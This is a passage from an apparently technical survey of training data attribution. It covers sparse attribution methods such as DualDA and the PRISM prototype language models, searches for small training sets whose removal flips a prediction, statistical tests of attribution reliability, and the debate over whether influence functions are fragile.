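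DualDA's speed is a clearer advantage. Once the features are in memory, each score is a single dot product, and explaining a test image takes at most 4 milliseconds, compared with 35 minutes for Koh and Liang's algorithm. With preparation time included, DualDA was 520 times faster than the fastest version of influence functions in the comparison. The abstract of the journal version, *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2025), gives a speed-up of up to 4,100,000 times, but that figure compares DualDA with Koh and Liang's algorithm on CIFAR-10 and leaves out preparation.

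The best value of C depended on the task:

| Task on Animals with Attributes 2 | Setting that helped |
|---|---|
| Find training images with a planted mark that misleads the network | Less sparse |
| Find images from the same subclass, after merging pairs of classes | Less sparse (score up from 0.45 to 0.70) |
| Find mislabelled training images | Sparser |
| Choose 10% of the images to retrain on | Sparser (accuracy of 51% at C = 0.00001, 87% at C = 10) |
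| Choose images whose removal lowers accuracy | Sparser (but less sparse on MNIST and CIFAR-10) |

A sparse list can miss training images that carry the planted mark. Once the classifier has learned the mark from a few images, other images with the same mark can have margins above 1 and get a score of zero. On MNIST, DualDA failed to find the marked images at each of its three standard settings, but found them perfectly at C = 10⁻⁹.

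The removal test also gives some evidence about retraining without the support vectors. Animals with Attributes 2 has 50 classes, so if the positive scores for each class at C = 0.1 belong to about 0.1% of the training images, only about 5% of the images are support vectors. Yolcu and colleagues removed the 10% of images with the largest average scores, which should include all the support vectors, and retrained the network. Accuracy was 94.2%, higher than after removing the top 10% according to any other method, and compared with 86.0% for Koh and Liang's algorithm. The network evidently learned the task just as well without the images that the support vector machine had used, though some individual predictions may have flipped.

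DualDA looked much better when only the lowest-ranked 10% of the images remained, with an accuracy of 12% at C = 10, but this result may be due more to the order of the tied images than to the scores. Nearly all the scores are zero at that setting, so they cannot determine which images come last. As more images were kept, accuracy rose almost in proportion to their share (26% with a fifth, 51% with two fifths), as it would if the remaining images came from only some of the classes.

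### The case against cutting scores afterwards

Yolcu and colleagues argue that if dense scores are made sparse by dropping the small ones, the remaining scores may no longer reflect how the model makes its predictions. They tested this on representer points. For each class, they kept only the largest coefficients, as many as DualDA had support vectors, and set the rest to zero. They then measured how similar the resulting model's last-layer weights, logits and predicted classes were to those of the original network.

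Before the cut, representer points and DualDA both matched the network closely. After it, the match for representer points worsened quickly. On Animals with Attributes 2 and MNIST, it was already poor at the mildest level of sparsity. It worsened less on CIFAR-10. Yolcu and colleagues conclude that the best results require a method that is sparse from the start.

The likely reason is that the small terms add up. If a logit of 10 consists of 20 terms of 0.1 and 8,000 terms of 0.001, keeping only the largest 20 leaves a logit of 2. But Yolcu and colleagues did not adjust the coefficients of the examples they kept. Refitting the last layer on only those examples might have restored much of the match, so the test does not show that a set chosen afterwards must be bad.

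The test is also only indirectly relevant to the thresholding that Park and colleagues used with TRAK, which removes scores for one target at a time. The test removed coefficients for the whole model, but an image with a modest coefficient may still have the highest score for an unusual target that closely resembles it. The test also measured agreement with the original network rather than the effect of retraining. Dropping small terms can ruin a sum meant to reproduce a logit and still improve predictions of what happens when the training set changes, as thresholding did for TRAK on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

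*Wrapper Boxes* (2023) calls an explanation complete if it includes every training example that supports the prediction. The cut makes an explanation incomplete. DualDA's explanations are complete, but only for the support vector machine.

### What a sparse last layer can explain

The zero scores are correct for the support vector machine itself, because deleting a training image with a margin above 1 and refitting leaves the weights unchanged. Yolcu and colleagues also prove that the DualDA score equals the support vector machine's influence function for any image whose margin is not exactly 1.

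Both results hold the features fixed, although every training image helped to shape them. Suppose a network learned to recognize muzzles and fur from 1,000 photographs of wolves. If those features are good, most of the photographs have margins above 1, so they get scores of zero, even though the network could not have learned the features without those photographs.

This omission is probably serious, since Feldman and Zhang's method and TRAK both did much worse when restricted to the last layer.

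Some sparsity is also guaranteed whatever the network has learned. The ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so 2,048 sufficiently varied training images are enough to express any last-layer weights exactly. The figure of 0.1% is the share of images that DualDA needs to express one class's weights, and is only weak evidence of how many images the prediction depends on.

### Language models that predict from prototypes

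Another approach is to train the whole network so that a few examples can explain it. *Training Deep Models to be Explained with Fewer Examples* (Iwata and Yoshikawa, 2021) fits a network and a sparse explanation model jointly, because a sparse model fitted afterwards may match the network poorly. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to models that predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Its architecture, PRISM, describes each prediction with a few prototypes, learned vectors that each represent a cluster of similar contexts in the training text.

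Let z be the last hidden layer's output, and W the matrix that turns it into a logit for every possible token. PRISM compares z with each prototype pᵢ and keeps the k most similar, with similarities sᵢ. Whatever their weighted sum fails to reproduce is the residual, r. The logits are then

$$Wz = Wr + \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} s_i\, W p_i .$$

For the sentence "it can be fixed with a little ___", a prototype for common phrases raised the logit of "bit", and a prototype for practical actions raised the logit of "help".

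The equation holds for any set of prototypes, because the residual makes up the difference. The logits are still Wz, as in an ordinary language model. The sparsity comes from extra terms in the training loss, which make the residual small and keep each prototype close to real training contexts. In a small model trained on children's stories, with k = 16, removing the prototypes increased the loss by 8.08, and removing the residual increased it by 0.64. The predictions therefore depend mostly on the prototypes, but an increase of 0.64 still nearly doubles the model's perplexity, a measure of error that is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between. With k = 8, removing the residual increased the loss by 0.95, so sparser predictions depended on it more.

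When Ley and colleagues added prototypes to a finished model and fine-tuned it, the prototypes provided 60% to 72% of the support for the correct token. In a model trained with prototypes from scratch, they provided 94%, with almost the same loss.

To measure how much PRISM lowers performance, Ley and colleagues trained PRISM and ordinary GPT-style models on the same 10 billion tokens and averaged each model's accuracy over seven benchmarks.

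| Training text and model size | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, PRISM | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu, 124 million parameters | 21.45 | 23.56 | 44.2% | 42.9% |
| FineWeb-Edu, 350 million | 17.83 | 20.22 | 46.2% | 44.9% |
| FineWeb-Edu, 760 million | 16.18 | 18.38 | 47.4% | 45.2% |
| FineWeb-Edu, 1.6 billion | 15.24 | 15.96 | 48.9% | 49.0% |
| Nemotron-CC, 1.6 billion | 15.50 | 17.90 | 49.7% | 47.3% |

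PRISM's perplexity was between 5% and 15% higher than that of ordinary models. The largest FineWeb-Edu model did best, but it came from a later run with more prototypes and a smaller k, so the improvement may not be due to size. On Nemotron-CC, PRISM needed 50 billion tokens to match the accuracy that the ordinary model reached with 10 billion. Training ran at 97% of the ordinary speed, so the extra computation is small. An earlier account of the project, *PRISM* (Ley and Adebayo, 2025), reported validation loss within 5% of that of ordinary models. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and the gap for the largest model amounted to about 12% in perplexity.

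A prediction can use few prototypes and still depend on many training examples. The largest FineWeb-Edu model uses at most 32 of its 16,384 prototypes for each token, but any number of passages may have shaped each prototype. Ley and Adebayo traced predictions to the training tokens nearest to the active prototypes. This method measures similarity, not the effect of removing those tokens from the training data.

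Ley and colleagues later added influence scores, which they calculated only for the prototypes. These scores were 470 times faster to compute than EK-FAC, a widely used approximation of the influence function, and the two methods' rankings of training passages overlapped substantially. The comparison covered five prompts to a model with 124 million parameters, and they did not retrain the model without the highest-ranked passages. They call such tests an important next step, since retraining can also change the earlier layers, which determine which prototypes become active.

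## Finding a small set whose removal changes the prediction

Influence scores suggest which examples to delete. Retraining without them then shows whether the set is decisive, whatever assumptions went into the scores.

### The search

Ilyas and colleagues look for a small decisive set in four steps:

1. Rank the training examples by their score for the target, with the most helpful first.
2. Delete the top 10, retrain 20 networks with different seeds, and average their margins on the target. Do the same for the top 20, 40, 80 and so on, up to 1,280.
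3. Fit a curve to these eight averages, on the assumption that the margin never rises as more examples go, and find the size at which the curve reaches zero.
4. Add 20% to that size, delete that many examples, and retrain to confirm the flip.

Suppose the average margin is 0.3 after deleting 160 images and −0.7 after deleting 320. A straight line between these points reaches zero at 208 images, and the last step raises this to 250.

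The extra 20% matters because the third step aims for a margin of exactly zero, where a small error in either direction determines whether the prediction flips. Adding it raised the share of targets that flipped on retraining from 67% to 92%.

A flip means that the average margin of the retrained networks is negative, so most of them can still be right. For example, margins of 1, 1 and −3 count as a flip, even though two of the three networks are right.

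A shortcut that needs no retraining is to add up the highest scores until their sum exceeds the margin, as in the toy example. The set sizes it gave correlated strongly with those from the full search on the same targets. But the shortcut cannot confirm that any particular set is decisive.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Ilyas and colleagues ran the search on 300 CIFAR-10 test images, 30 from each class, using datamodels fitted to 300,000 networks. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each class.

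| Targets flipped | Change to the training set | Images | Share of training set | As a share of one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Delete | under 40 | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| 25% | Delete | under 100 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 50% | Delete | 200 to 250 | 0.4% to 0.5% | 4% to 5% |
| 50% | Relabel | 35 | 0.07% | 0.7% |

The paper's introduction reports that half of the predictions flip after fewer than 200 training examples are removed, but its results section gives the figure as 250 or fewer.

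The same search, run on 100 of the targets, worked less well with four other rankings: similarity to the target in the network's last hidden layer, influence functions, TracIn, and a random order of images from the target's own class. Even the best of these required deleting more than 600 images to flip 20% of the targets, while datamodels required 40. Retraining confirmed only 60% of the sets from these rankings, compared with over 90% for datamodels. The influence functions covered only the last layer, so the comparison did not test the strongest gradient methods.

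Randomly deleting even half of the images in the training set lowers accuracy by only about three percentage points.

Park and colleagues later ran the same search with TRAK. Scores from 100 networks found decisive sets about as well as datamodels fitted to 50,000 networks. Soft thresholding does little harm to this search, which uses only the order of the scores, because the surviving scores stay in the same order. It becomes a problem only if the decisive set is larger than the number of helpful examples that keep a nonzero score.

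For the relabelling test, Ilyas and colleagues relabelled the highest-scoring images as the wrong class that the network rated highest for the target. Relabelling an image removes its support for the correct class and adds support for the wrong one, so it should affect the prediction more than deleting the image would. They point out that consistent false labels can flip a prediction even when the target has a large data support. The figure of 35 therefore measures how easily false labels can mislead the network, and is weaker evidence of how many images the original prediction needed.

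### Why a confirmed set may not be the smallest

If deleting 200 images flips a prediction, the smallest decisive set has at most 200 images and could have far fewer. Ruling out a smaller one would mean testing every smaller set, and there are about 10⁵⁶² ways to choose 199 images from 50,000.

Near-duplicates can make a search miss a much smaller set. Suppose a target has a margin of 1.00 and resembles two near-duplicate training images, u and v. Removing either one leaves the margin at 1.00, but removing both lowers it to 0.10. Twelve other images each add 0.15 to the margin, whatever else is in the training set.

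Deleting u or v alone does not change the margin, so a ranking by leave-one-out effect puts them below the other twelve examples. The search therefore deletes seven of the twelve, which lowers the margin by 1.05, and retraining confirms that the prediction flips. But deleting u and v together lowers the margin by 0.90, and deleting any one of the twelve as well brings it to −0.05, so the smallest decisive set has only three examples.

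Putting images back one at a time would not reveal the mistake. Restoring any one of the seven raises the margin to 0.10 and makes the prediction right again, so each one looks necessary.

Scores estimated from random halves of the training set do better. Half of the subsets that leave out u also leave out v, so u gets a score of 0.45, and so does v. The two scores add up to exactly the right group effect. This works less well as the number of near-duplicates grows:

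| Near-duplicates, of which the network needs one | Score of each, from random halves | Sum of scores | True effect of deleting all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.225 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.056 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.90 |

If the training set contains ten copies of an example, a random half of the set almost always includes at least one, so each copy's score is close to zero and a threshold on the scores would probably discard all ten.

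Summed scores can also overstate a group's effect. Suppose a network learns to recognize an unusual pose only if it is trained on both photographs p and q, and that this ability contributes 0.50 of a prediction's 0.80 margin. Deleting either photograph removes the whole contribution, so each has a leave-one-out effect of 0.50. Summing these effects gives a predicted margin of −0.20 without the pair, but the actual margin is 0.30, because deleting the second photograph has no further effect.

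Retraining exposes this second error because the prediction fails to flip. It does not expose the first, because removing the set still flips the prediction even though a smaller set would be enough. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, a group of related examples generally has an effect at least as large as the sum of their individual effects. If that holds for images, searches based on single-example scores will tend to produce decisive sets that are too large.

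### How often predicted flips fail

*How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (Yang, Jain and Wallace, 2023) studies the same problem for binary text classifiers. It uses logistic regression, which is quick to retrain and suits influence functions well, with either word counts or fixed BERT features as inputs.

The simpler algorithm adds up the estimated effects of removing training examples on the predicted probability until the total crosses the classification threshold. A second algorithm then tries to shrink the set. It estimates how the model would change without those examples, scores them again under the changed model, and looks for a smaller group among them that would be enough to change the prediction. It repeats this until the set stops shrinking, which takes 2.3 passes on average.

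The results below are for the BERT features. "Flipped" is the share of all test examples for which the algorithm found a set and retraining without that set changed the prediction.

| Task | Training texts | Set found | Average size, simple | Flipped, simple | Average size, repeated | Flipped, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 6,920 | 79% | 484 | 76% | 303 | 72% |
| Essay grades | 11,678 | 9% | 484 | 9% | 135 | 8% |
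| Emotions | 9,025 | 83% | 524 | 78% | 327 | 71% |
| Hate speech | 9,632 | 53% | 546 | 49% | 239 | 44% |
| Tweets | 18,000 | 90% | 858 | 73% | 569 | 68% |

Scoring the examples again made the sets 34% to 72% smaller, but slightly more of the predicted flips failed. On tweets, about a quarter of the sets from the second algorithm did not flip the prediction, even though the model was only a logistic regression.

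For most essays, neither algorithm found a set. This is like the toy example with a margin of 3.00, where the combined estimated effect of all the helpful examples is too small to change the answer.

Average set sizes range from 1% to 4% of the training data, a larger share than the CIFAR-10 median. Large sets pull these averages up, though, and many predictions changed after only tens of deletions. One changed after a single deletion. The model had wrongly classed a favourable film review as negative because of an unfavourable training review that also mentioned sex and drugs.

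Yang and colleagues suggest that people could use such sets to contest a decision. For example, a student might argue that an irrelevant training essay should not have determined a grade. They acknowledge a difficulty, which is that several sets may each be enough to flip the same prediction. The set may also depend on the random seed when training is random.

Yang, Xu and Yu (2023) found in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* that relabelling fewer than 2% of the training examples could always flip a prediction. Their classifiers had two categories and a loss with a single minimum, so the result does not carry over directly to deep networks.

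### Scoring again after each deletion

A greedy search ranks the examples once and deletes from the top. Hu and colleagues prove that this can fail even in linear regression, starting with the first choice. The influence function leaves out a factor of 1/(1 − h), where h is the example's leverage. It therefore ranks an example with a score of 0.40 and a leverage of 0.1 above one with a score of 0.30 and a leverage of 0.5, although the first has a true effect of 0.44 and the second 0.60.

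Correcting for leverage gives the exact effect of removing each single example, but ranking examples by these effects can still lead to the wrong pair. Hu and colleagues prove that this can happen with clusters of copies and with examples that partly cancel each other.

An adaptive greedy search deletes only the top example, refits the model, scores the remaining examples again, and repeats. This handles p and q, because q's effect drops to zero once p is deleted and the search moves on to other examples. It does not help with u and v, because both have zero effect until one is deleted, so their scores give no reason to delete either. Hu and colleagues find the same pattern in their proofs, where adaptive search can solve the cancellation problem for pairs but still fails on clusters of copies.

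In tests on a linear regression for concrete strength, a logistic regression for waveforms, and a small two-layer network for MNIST, removing the sets found by the adaptive search changed predictions more on average than removing those found by the other search. This was true at every set size tested, and the adaptive search also had the larger effect on more of the test examples.

The obstacle for larger networks is computation. Deleting 200 images one at a time and training 20 networks after each deletion would take 4,000 training runs for a single target. The CIFAR-10 search took 160 because it tested only eight set sizes. Even for the small MNIST network, Hu and colleagues had to approximate some steps.

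*Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) compared a wider range of methods on linear regression. It tested whether each method could detect that deleting less than 1% of the data would reverse the sign of an estimated effect. Methods that add up single-example effects missed some real reversals, often because one outlier hid the influence of another. Adaptive greedy search was the only method that passed every test, and it was much faster than some more elaborate ones.

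### An exact search for one kind of model

A method passes those tests by finding some small set whose removal reverses the result. Finding the set with the largest effect is harder. The 2026 paper *Finding Most Influential Sets* solves this problem exactly for a single coefficient in a linear regression, after adjusting for any other variables.

The key is that the effect of deleting a set S is a ratio:

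$$\text{effect}(S) = \frac{\sum_{i \in S} w_i}{T - \sum_{i \in S} c_i}.$$

Here wᵢ measures how strongly example i pulls the coefficient in the chosen direction, cᵢ measures how much it stabilizes the coefficient, and T is the sum of all the cᵢ. Deleting examples with large cᵢ shrinks the denominator, which magnifies the effect of the other examples in the set.

Suppose T is 10 and the three examples that matter have these values:

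| Example | w | c | Effect of deleting it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| B | 1.9 | 4 | 0.32 |
| C | 1.9 | 4 | 0.32 |

A greedy search deletes A first. With a second deletion, the largest effect it can reach is 4.9/5 = 0.98, whereas deleting B and C gives 3.8/2 = 1.90. Adaptive scoring does not help, because the search cannot put A back.

The exact algorithm can drop A. It gives each example a score of wᵢ + ηcᵢ, starting with η = 0, and selects the k highest. It then sets η to the effect of the selected set and repeats until the selection stops changing. With k = 2, it first selects A and B, which makes η 0.98. The new scores are 3.98 for A and 5.82 each for B and C, so it switches to B and C. This makes η 1.90, which leaves the selection unchanged, so the search ends.

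In the paper's timing tests, the algorithm usually needed three rounds and never more than six. It took less than 0.2 seconds to choose 100,000 examples out of a million.

On real datasets, the greedy search usually found a set whose removal had close to the largest possible effect, though often not the set with the largest effect. In data from a trial of small loans in Mongolia, one early choice caused the search to find sets with much less effect than the best ones at many larger set sizes.

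The best set of one size is often not part of the best set of the next size, as when A is the best single example to remove but B and C are the best pair. Taking the top examples from a fixed ranking always puts each smaller set inside the larger ones, so in such cases no ranking can be right at every size, however accurate its scores. The same limit applies to the CIFAR-10 search if training examples interact this way in deep networks.

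An exact search can also show that no small set exists. One test used a regression fitted to 5,749 sentence pairs to predict how similar two sentences are. Raising one prediction from 0.81 to above 1.0 required deleting at least 2,545 of the pairs, or 44%.

The algorithm works only when the effect of deleting examples has this ratio form. This is not the case when a deep network is retrained without them, so there is still no way to confirm that a decisive set for a network is the smallest.

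### What makes a result easy to overturn

Economists developed the same search to check whether a study's conclusion would hold without a small part of its data. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) define the Perturbation-Inducing Proportion as the smallest share of the data whose removal changes a result by a given amount. To estimate it, they rank the observations by approximate influence and add up the scores until the total reaches that amount. They also recommend rerunning the analysis without the selected observations, which can prove that a conclusion is fragile but not that it is robust.

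In a study of small loans to about 16,500 households in Mexico, removing one household reverses the sign of the estimated effect on profit. Huang and colleagues report that removing 15 produces a statistically significant result in the opposite direction.

*Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023) applies the method to *differential expression* analysis, which looks for genes that are more active in one group of cells than another. It notes that the approximation is most accurate when the removed set is small.

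Broderick and colleagues show that a result can be fragile even without outliers or a badly chosen model. Fragility depends on the size of the result relative to the noise in the data, and collecting more data does not remove it. If the observations' influences follow a bell curve, deleting the most influential 1% moves the estimate by about 0.027 × √N standard errors, where N is the number of observations. For 16,500 observations, that is 3.4 standard errors, enough to reverse many results that pass the usual test of significance. For a million observations, it is 27. The shift can be this large because the standard error measures how much an estimate varies by chance, while the deleted observations are chosen deliberately.

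### Are 200 images few?

The same calculation applies to CIFAR-10. Suppose all 50,000 training images influence a target, with effects that follow a bell curve around zero and add up exactly. If deleting the 200 most helpful images is just enough to flip a prediction with a margin of 1.00, the effects have a standard deviation of 0.0017. The largest effect is about 0.007, and the top 200 account for 1.5% of the total absolute influence.

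Apart from seed noise, this prediction's margin would vary with a standard deviation of 0.19 between models trained on random halves of the training set, so nearly all of them would classify the target correctly. Removing 200 images can therefore change a prediction even when influence is spread across the whole training set. The search picks the 200 images out of 50,000 whose removal lowers the margin most, and their small effects add up because they are in the same direction.

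Sets of fewer than 40 images are stronger evidence of concentration. Under the same bell curve, removing the top 40 could flip the target only if about 11% of networks trained on random halves of the data already misclassified it. If a prediction is more secure than that and still flips when 40 images are removed, a few images must have unusually large effects. However, some of the 20% of targets in this group may have been insecure, because the network misclassifies 7% of test images even with the full training set, and a random sample of targets would include some of those.

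If all 200 images belong to the target's class, they make up 4% of it. They could be most of the class's photographs of a particular kind, such as planes against a blue sky. It would not be surprising if a network trained without them misclassified another photograph of that kind.

The median is also a poor guide to individual targets. A quarter of the targets flipped after fewer than 100 deletions, but the search needed more than about 200 for half of them. It established no upper bound for the few targets whose predictions did not flip when the model was retrained without the selected images. Each confirmed size is only an upper bound, so some targets that appear to depend on hundreds of images may have a much smaller decisive set that the ranking missed.

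## Checking whether the identified examples are reliable

A training example can reach the top of a list because it matters, or because of the seeds, the settings of the attribution method or the choice of architecture. Five checks help to tell these apart:

1. Compute the scores again from networks trained with new seeds.
2. Compare the top k examples on the old and new lists.
3. Change the method's settings and see whether the list changes.
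4. Repeat the analysis with another architecture.
5. Retrain without the chosen examples, and compare the result with retraining without an equal number of random ones.

The first four checks test the list. Only the fifth measures what the examples do to the prediction.

### How many networks a test needs

Example a in the toy example has a score of 0.60. Suppose that the margins of networks trained on the same data have a standard deviation of 0.9. To test the score, train n networks with a and n without it. The difference between the two average margins has a standard error of

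$$0.9\sqrt{2/n}.$$

With 25 networks in each group, the standard error is about 0.25. An estimated effect of 0.60 is 2.4 standard errors from zero, and noise alone would produce one that large only about 2% of the time. That is fairly convincing if a is the only example tested. But if someone tests all 50,000 training examples, about 900 with no effect would look at least as influential as a.

The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. For an overall rate of 5%, each of the 50,000 tests gets a rate of one in a million, so an effect must exceed 4.89 standard errors. For an estimate of 0.60 to pass, each group needs

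$$n = 2\left(\frac{4.89 \times 0.9}{0.60}\right)^2 \approx 108.$$

Even then, if the true effect is exactly 0.60, the estimate falls below the cutoff half the time. The last column gives the number of networks needed for an 80% chance of passing.

| Examples tested | Cutoff (standard errors) | Networks per group | For an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, chosen in advance | 1.96 | 18 | 36 |
| 20 candidates | 3.02 | 42 | 68 |
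| All 50,000 | 4.89 | 108 | 148 |

Deleting every example in turn and training 108 networks each time would take 5.4 million training runs. Picking 20 candidates by their scores and testing only those takes far fewer. With 42 networks per group, the test takes 882 runs, because all the candidates can share one group trained on the full data and each needs only one more group trained without it. The test needs new networks that played no part in the scoring, because noise that inflated an example's score also helped it onto the shortlist.

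Training each network on a random half of the training set takes even less computation, because every network counts towards the test of every example. The spread is larger, though, because the rest of the training set also varies. At the noise level that Vary and colleagues estimated for a small CIFAR-10 classifier, the standard deviation would rise from 0.9 to about 1.02, and about 280 networks would be enough for all 50,000 tests.

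These numbers are for a very large effect. An effect of 0.06 takes 100 times as many networks. In the earlier bell-curve calculation, where deleting 200 images is just enough to flip a prediction, the largest single effect was 0.007, and confirming it by deletion would take about 790,000 networks per group. When influence is spread across so many images, there is no point in testing them one at a time, but the effect of the whole set is easy to measure.

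Using the same seeds in both groups can reduce the number of networks needed, by half if the margins of networks that share a seed have a correlation of 0.5. The correlation may be much lower in practice because, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out, deleting examples can move later ones into different batches.

Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error of a prediction about one retrained network into two parts:

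$$(\text{prediction} - \text{average outcome})^2 + \text{variance due to the seed}.$$

A better attribution method can reduce only the first part. The second part is a variance, which is 0.81 when the standard deviation is 0.9, so even a perfect method's estimate of a single network's margin would typically be off by 0.9. If the prediction doesn't flip in one retrained network, that is therefore only weak evidence against a list.

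### Comparing the lists

Suppose again that 50 of 50,000 images each have a true influence of 0.10 and the others have none. An analyst computes all the scores twice, from separate groups of networks, and compares the two top-50 lists.

| Random error in each score | Relative number of networks | Influential images in each top 50 | Images on both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.025 | 4 | 36 | 25 |
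| 0.0125 | 16 | 50 | 50 |

The lists in the first row share almost no images, although the same 50 images matter both times. Low overlap may therefore mean only that the scores come from too few networks, and the remedy is to add more networks and compare again. If the overlap stays low, many images probably have nearly equal influence, so small errors in the scores determine which ones make the list.

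A common measure of overlap is the Jaccard similarity, the number of examples on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of 100 share 70 examples, it is 70/130, or 0.54. Panda and colleagues used it to compare training runs of a small network on part of MNIST, and found low consistency for influence functions, TRAK and TracIn when only the order of the data changed. In one comparison, they swapped only the first two images of a single class. The image that originally came first had a high score when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came later.

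Their own method gave steadier scores. For Llama-3.1-8B, the standard deviation of an example's score across three runs, divided by the size of its mean, was on average 64% lower than for LESS, a version of TracIn adapted to language models. This ratio becomes very large when the mean is close to zero, so an average over the whole training set gives heavy weight to examples that hardly matter. But the scores of the highest-ranked examples also varied less across runs, which is the more useful result.

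*From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) measured how stable each method's ranking of training tasks was across seeds and saved versions of models trained on synthetic tables. Stability was 0.85 for influence functions, 0.80 for TracIn, 0.78 for TRAK and 0.70 for similarity between internal representations. Small errors changed the order of tasks that could partly replace one another. Adding up the scores of tasks produced by the same generating mechanism raised stability to 0.91 for influence functions and 0.84 for both TracIn and TRAK, but only to 0.72 for representation similarity. Even stable methods can disagree with one another about which tasks matter.

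Mismatching examples between training runs can make stable results look random. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) measures how fine-tuned image classifiers forget individual training images, which is a different quantity from influence but raises the same problem. An earlier version matched images between runs by row number, although each run had its own random subset in its own order. The correlations were between 0.002 and 0.137, and the paper concluded that forgetting was not reproducible. Matching the images by file path raised the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.53. Ten runs give 45 pairs to compare but only ten independent results, so the corrected paper calculates uncertainty by resampling runs instead of pairs.

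New seeds do not show what happens if the training data change slightly. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* calculates what share of pairs of training images are certain to keep their order under any small shift in the data. For TRAK on CIFAR-10, the share was 0% with ordinary distances and 68.7% with distances rescaled by the spread of the network's own features. Much of this improvement comes from the definition of "small". The rescaled distance counts shifts as larger in directions where the features vary little. Those shifts disturb the scores most, and the guarantee covers fewer of them because fewer count as small.

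### The dispute over fragility

Early debate about reliability mostly concerned influence functions. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared estimated effects with the actual effects of deleting one training example and continuing to train. On Iris, a set of 150 flowers, the networks were small enough that the Hessian could be computed exactly. The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97 for a network trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers lowered it too.

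For larger networks, they took the test image with the highest loss and its 40 most influential training images. These are the rank correlations for networks trained with weight decay:

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network (2,600 parameters) | 0.87 | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

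Accuracy falls as the networks get deeper, but each figure comes from one test image. With 40 points, a rank correlation has a standard error of up to about 0.16, so neighbouring rows are hard to tell apart. The correlation also depended heavily on the choice of test image, ranging from 0.38 to 0.92 for the small network.

On ImageNet, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images that Basu and colleagues tried. When they continued training without deleting anything, the loss on one of these images fell by 0.679. A change that large can easily hide the effect of removing one photograph out of 1.2 million, so the low correlations are weak evidence against the influence function itself.

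Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, replied that the evaluation caused at least some of the fragility. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no significant effect of width or depth. They also objected to two parts of the procedure:

- Rank correlation ignores the size of the effects. They show two networks that both have a correlation of about 0.85, although the estimates follow the true values closely for one and deviate widely for the other.
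- Continuing to train may not match retraining from scratch. On MNIST, the loss jumped around after a deletion, which suggests that the network left the minimum that the formula describes.

Basu and colleagues had checked the second point and found that the two kinds of retraining gave similar correlations. Epifano and colleagues mostly agree with them on the larger datasets, where they also saw accuracy fall sharply as networks grew and found a significant correlation only for a small network on MNIST. A non-significant result on Iris does not prove that network size has no effect there. Epifano and colleagues conclude that the evaluation is flawed and so cannot show whether influence functions are accurate.

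Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, studied the noise in the true leave-one-out effects by treating each effect as a random quantity with its own mean and variance. They used tiny training sets, with 150 images from three MNIST classes or 500 from CIFAR-10, so they could test every pair of a training image and a test image. For each deletion, they trained ten networks with the image and ten without it, and saved each network at five points late in training. They then used a t-test to calculate a p-value, the probability that noise alone would produce an average effect at least as large.

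| Network | Training set | What differed between runs | Average p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer convolutional | MNIST | Batches | 0.025 |
| Two-layer convolutional | MNIST | Initial parameters | 0.331 |
| Two-layer convolutional | CIFAR-10 | Batches | 0.487 |
| Two-layer convolutional | CIFAR-10 | Initial parameters | 0.692 |
| Three-layer convolutional | MNIST | Batches | 0.370 |
| Vision transformer, partly fine-tuned | MNIST | Batches | 0.786 |

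Noise was larger than the effect for most pairs, and it mattered more when the initial parameters varied or the network was more complex. But the p-values are only a rough guide. If no image had any effect, a well-calibrated test would give an average p-value of 0.5, so averages of 0.692 and 0.786 suggest that the test is flawed. One likely reason is that the variance formula ignores the fact that the networks with and without an image started from the same parameters. The formula also treats all 2,500 pairings of the 50 saved networks in each group as independent, which has the opposite effect of lowering the p-values.

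On MNIST, a score based on the cosine between two gradients was far more stable than the effects it was meant to estimate. When the initial parameters varied, its average p-value was 0.003, compared with 0.331 for the true effects. Agreement between the score's lists would therefore have been no evidence that they were right. Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution only for pairs whose effect is large relative to the noise. Such pairs were rare, but they appeared in most of the experiments.

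Later work explains much of the dispute. MAGIC, the method of Ilyas and Engstrom, predicts the effects of deleting training examples almost perfectly, which shows that a deep network's response can be predicted, at least when training is smooth and the deletions are small. Earlier methods did much worse on the same tests, so their approximations were poor at predicting how one particular network would change.

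For methods that use ordinary training runs, the main remedy has been to average over several networks, which takes a lot of computation. *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution* reduces this computation by making variants of a network, with random units switched off or small trainable components added, instead of training each network independently. This cuts training time by up to 80% with similar accuracy. But the variants share much of their training, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent runs.

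### Changing the method's settings

One important setting is λ, the damping (or regularization) constant. In the earlier example with curvatures of 4 and 0.25, the influence function's multipliers were 0.25 and 4. With λ = 1, they become 0.2 and 0.8. With λ = 100, they are both about 0.01, so the ranking is almost the same as if the method ignored curvature.

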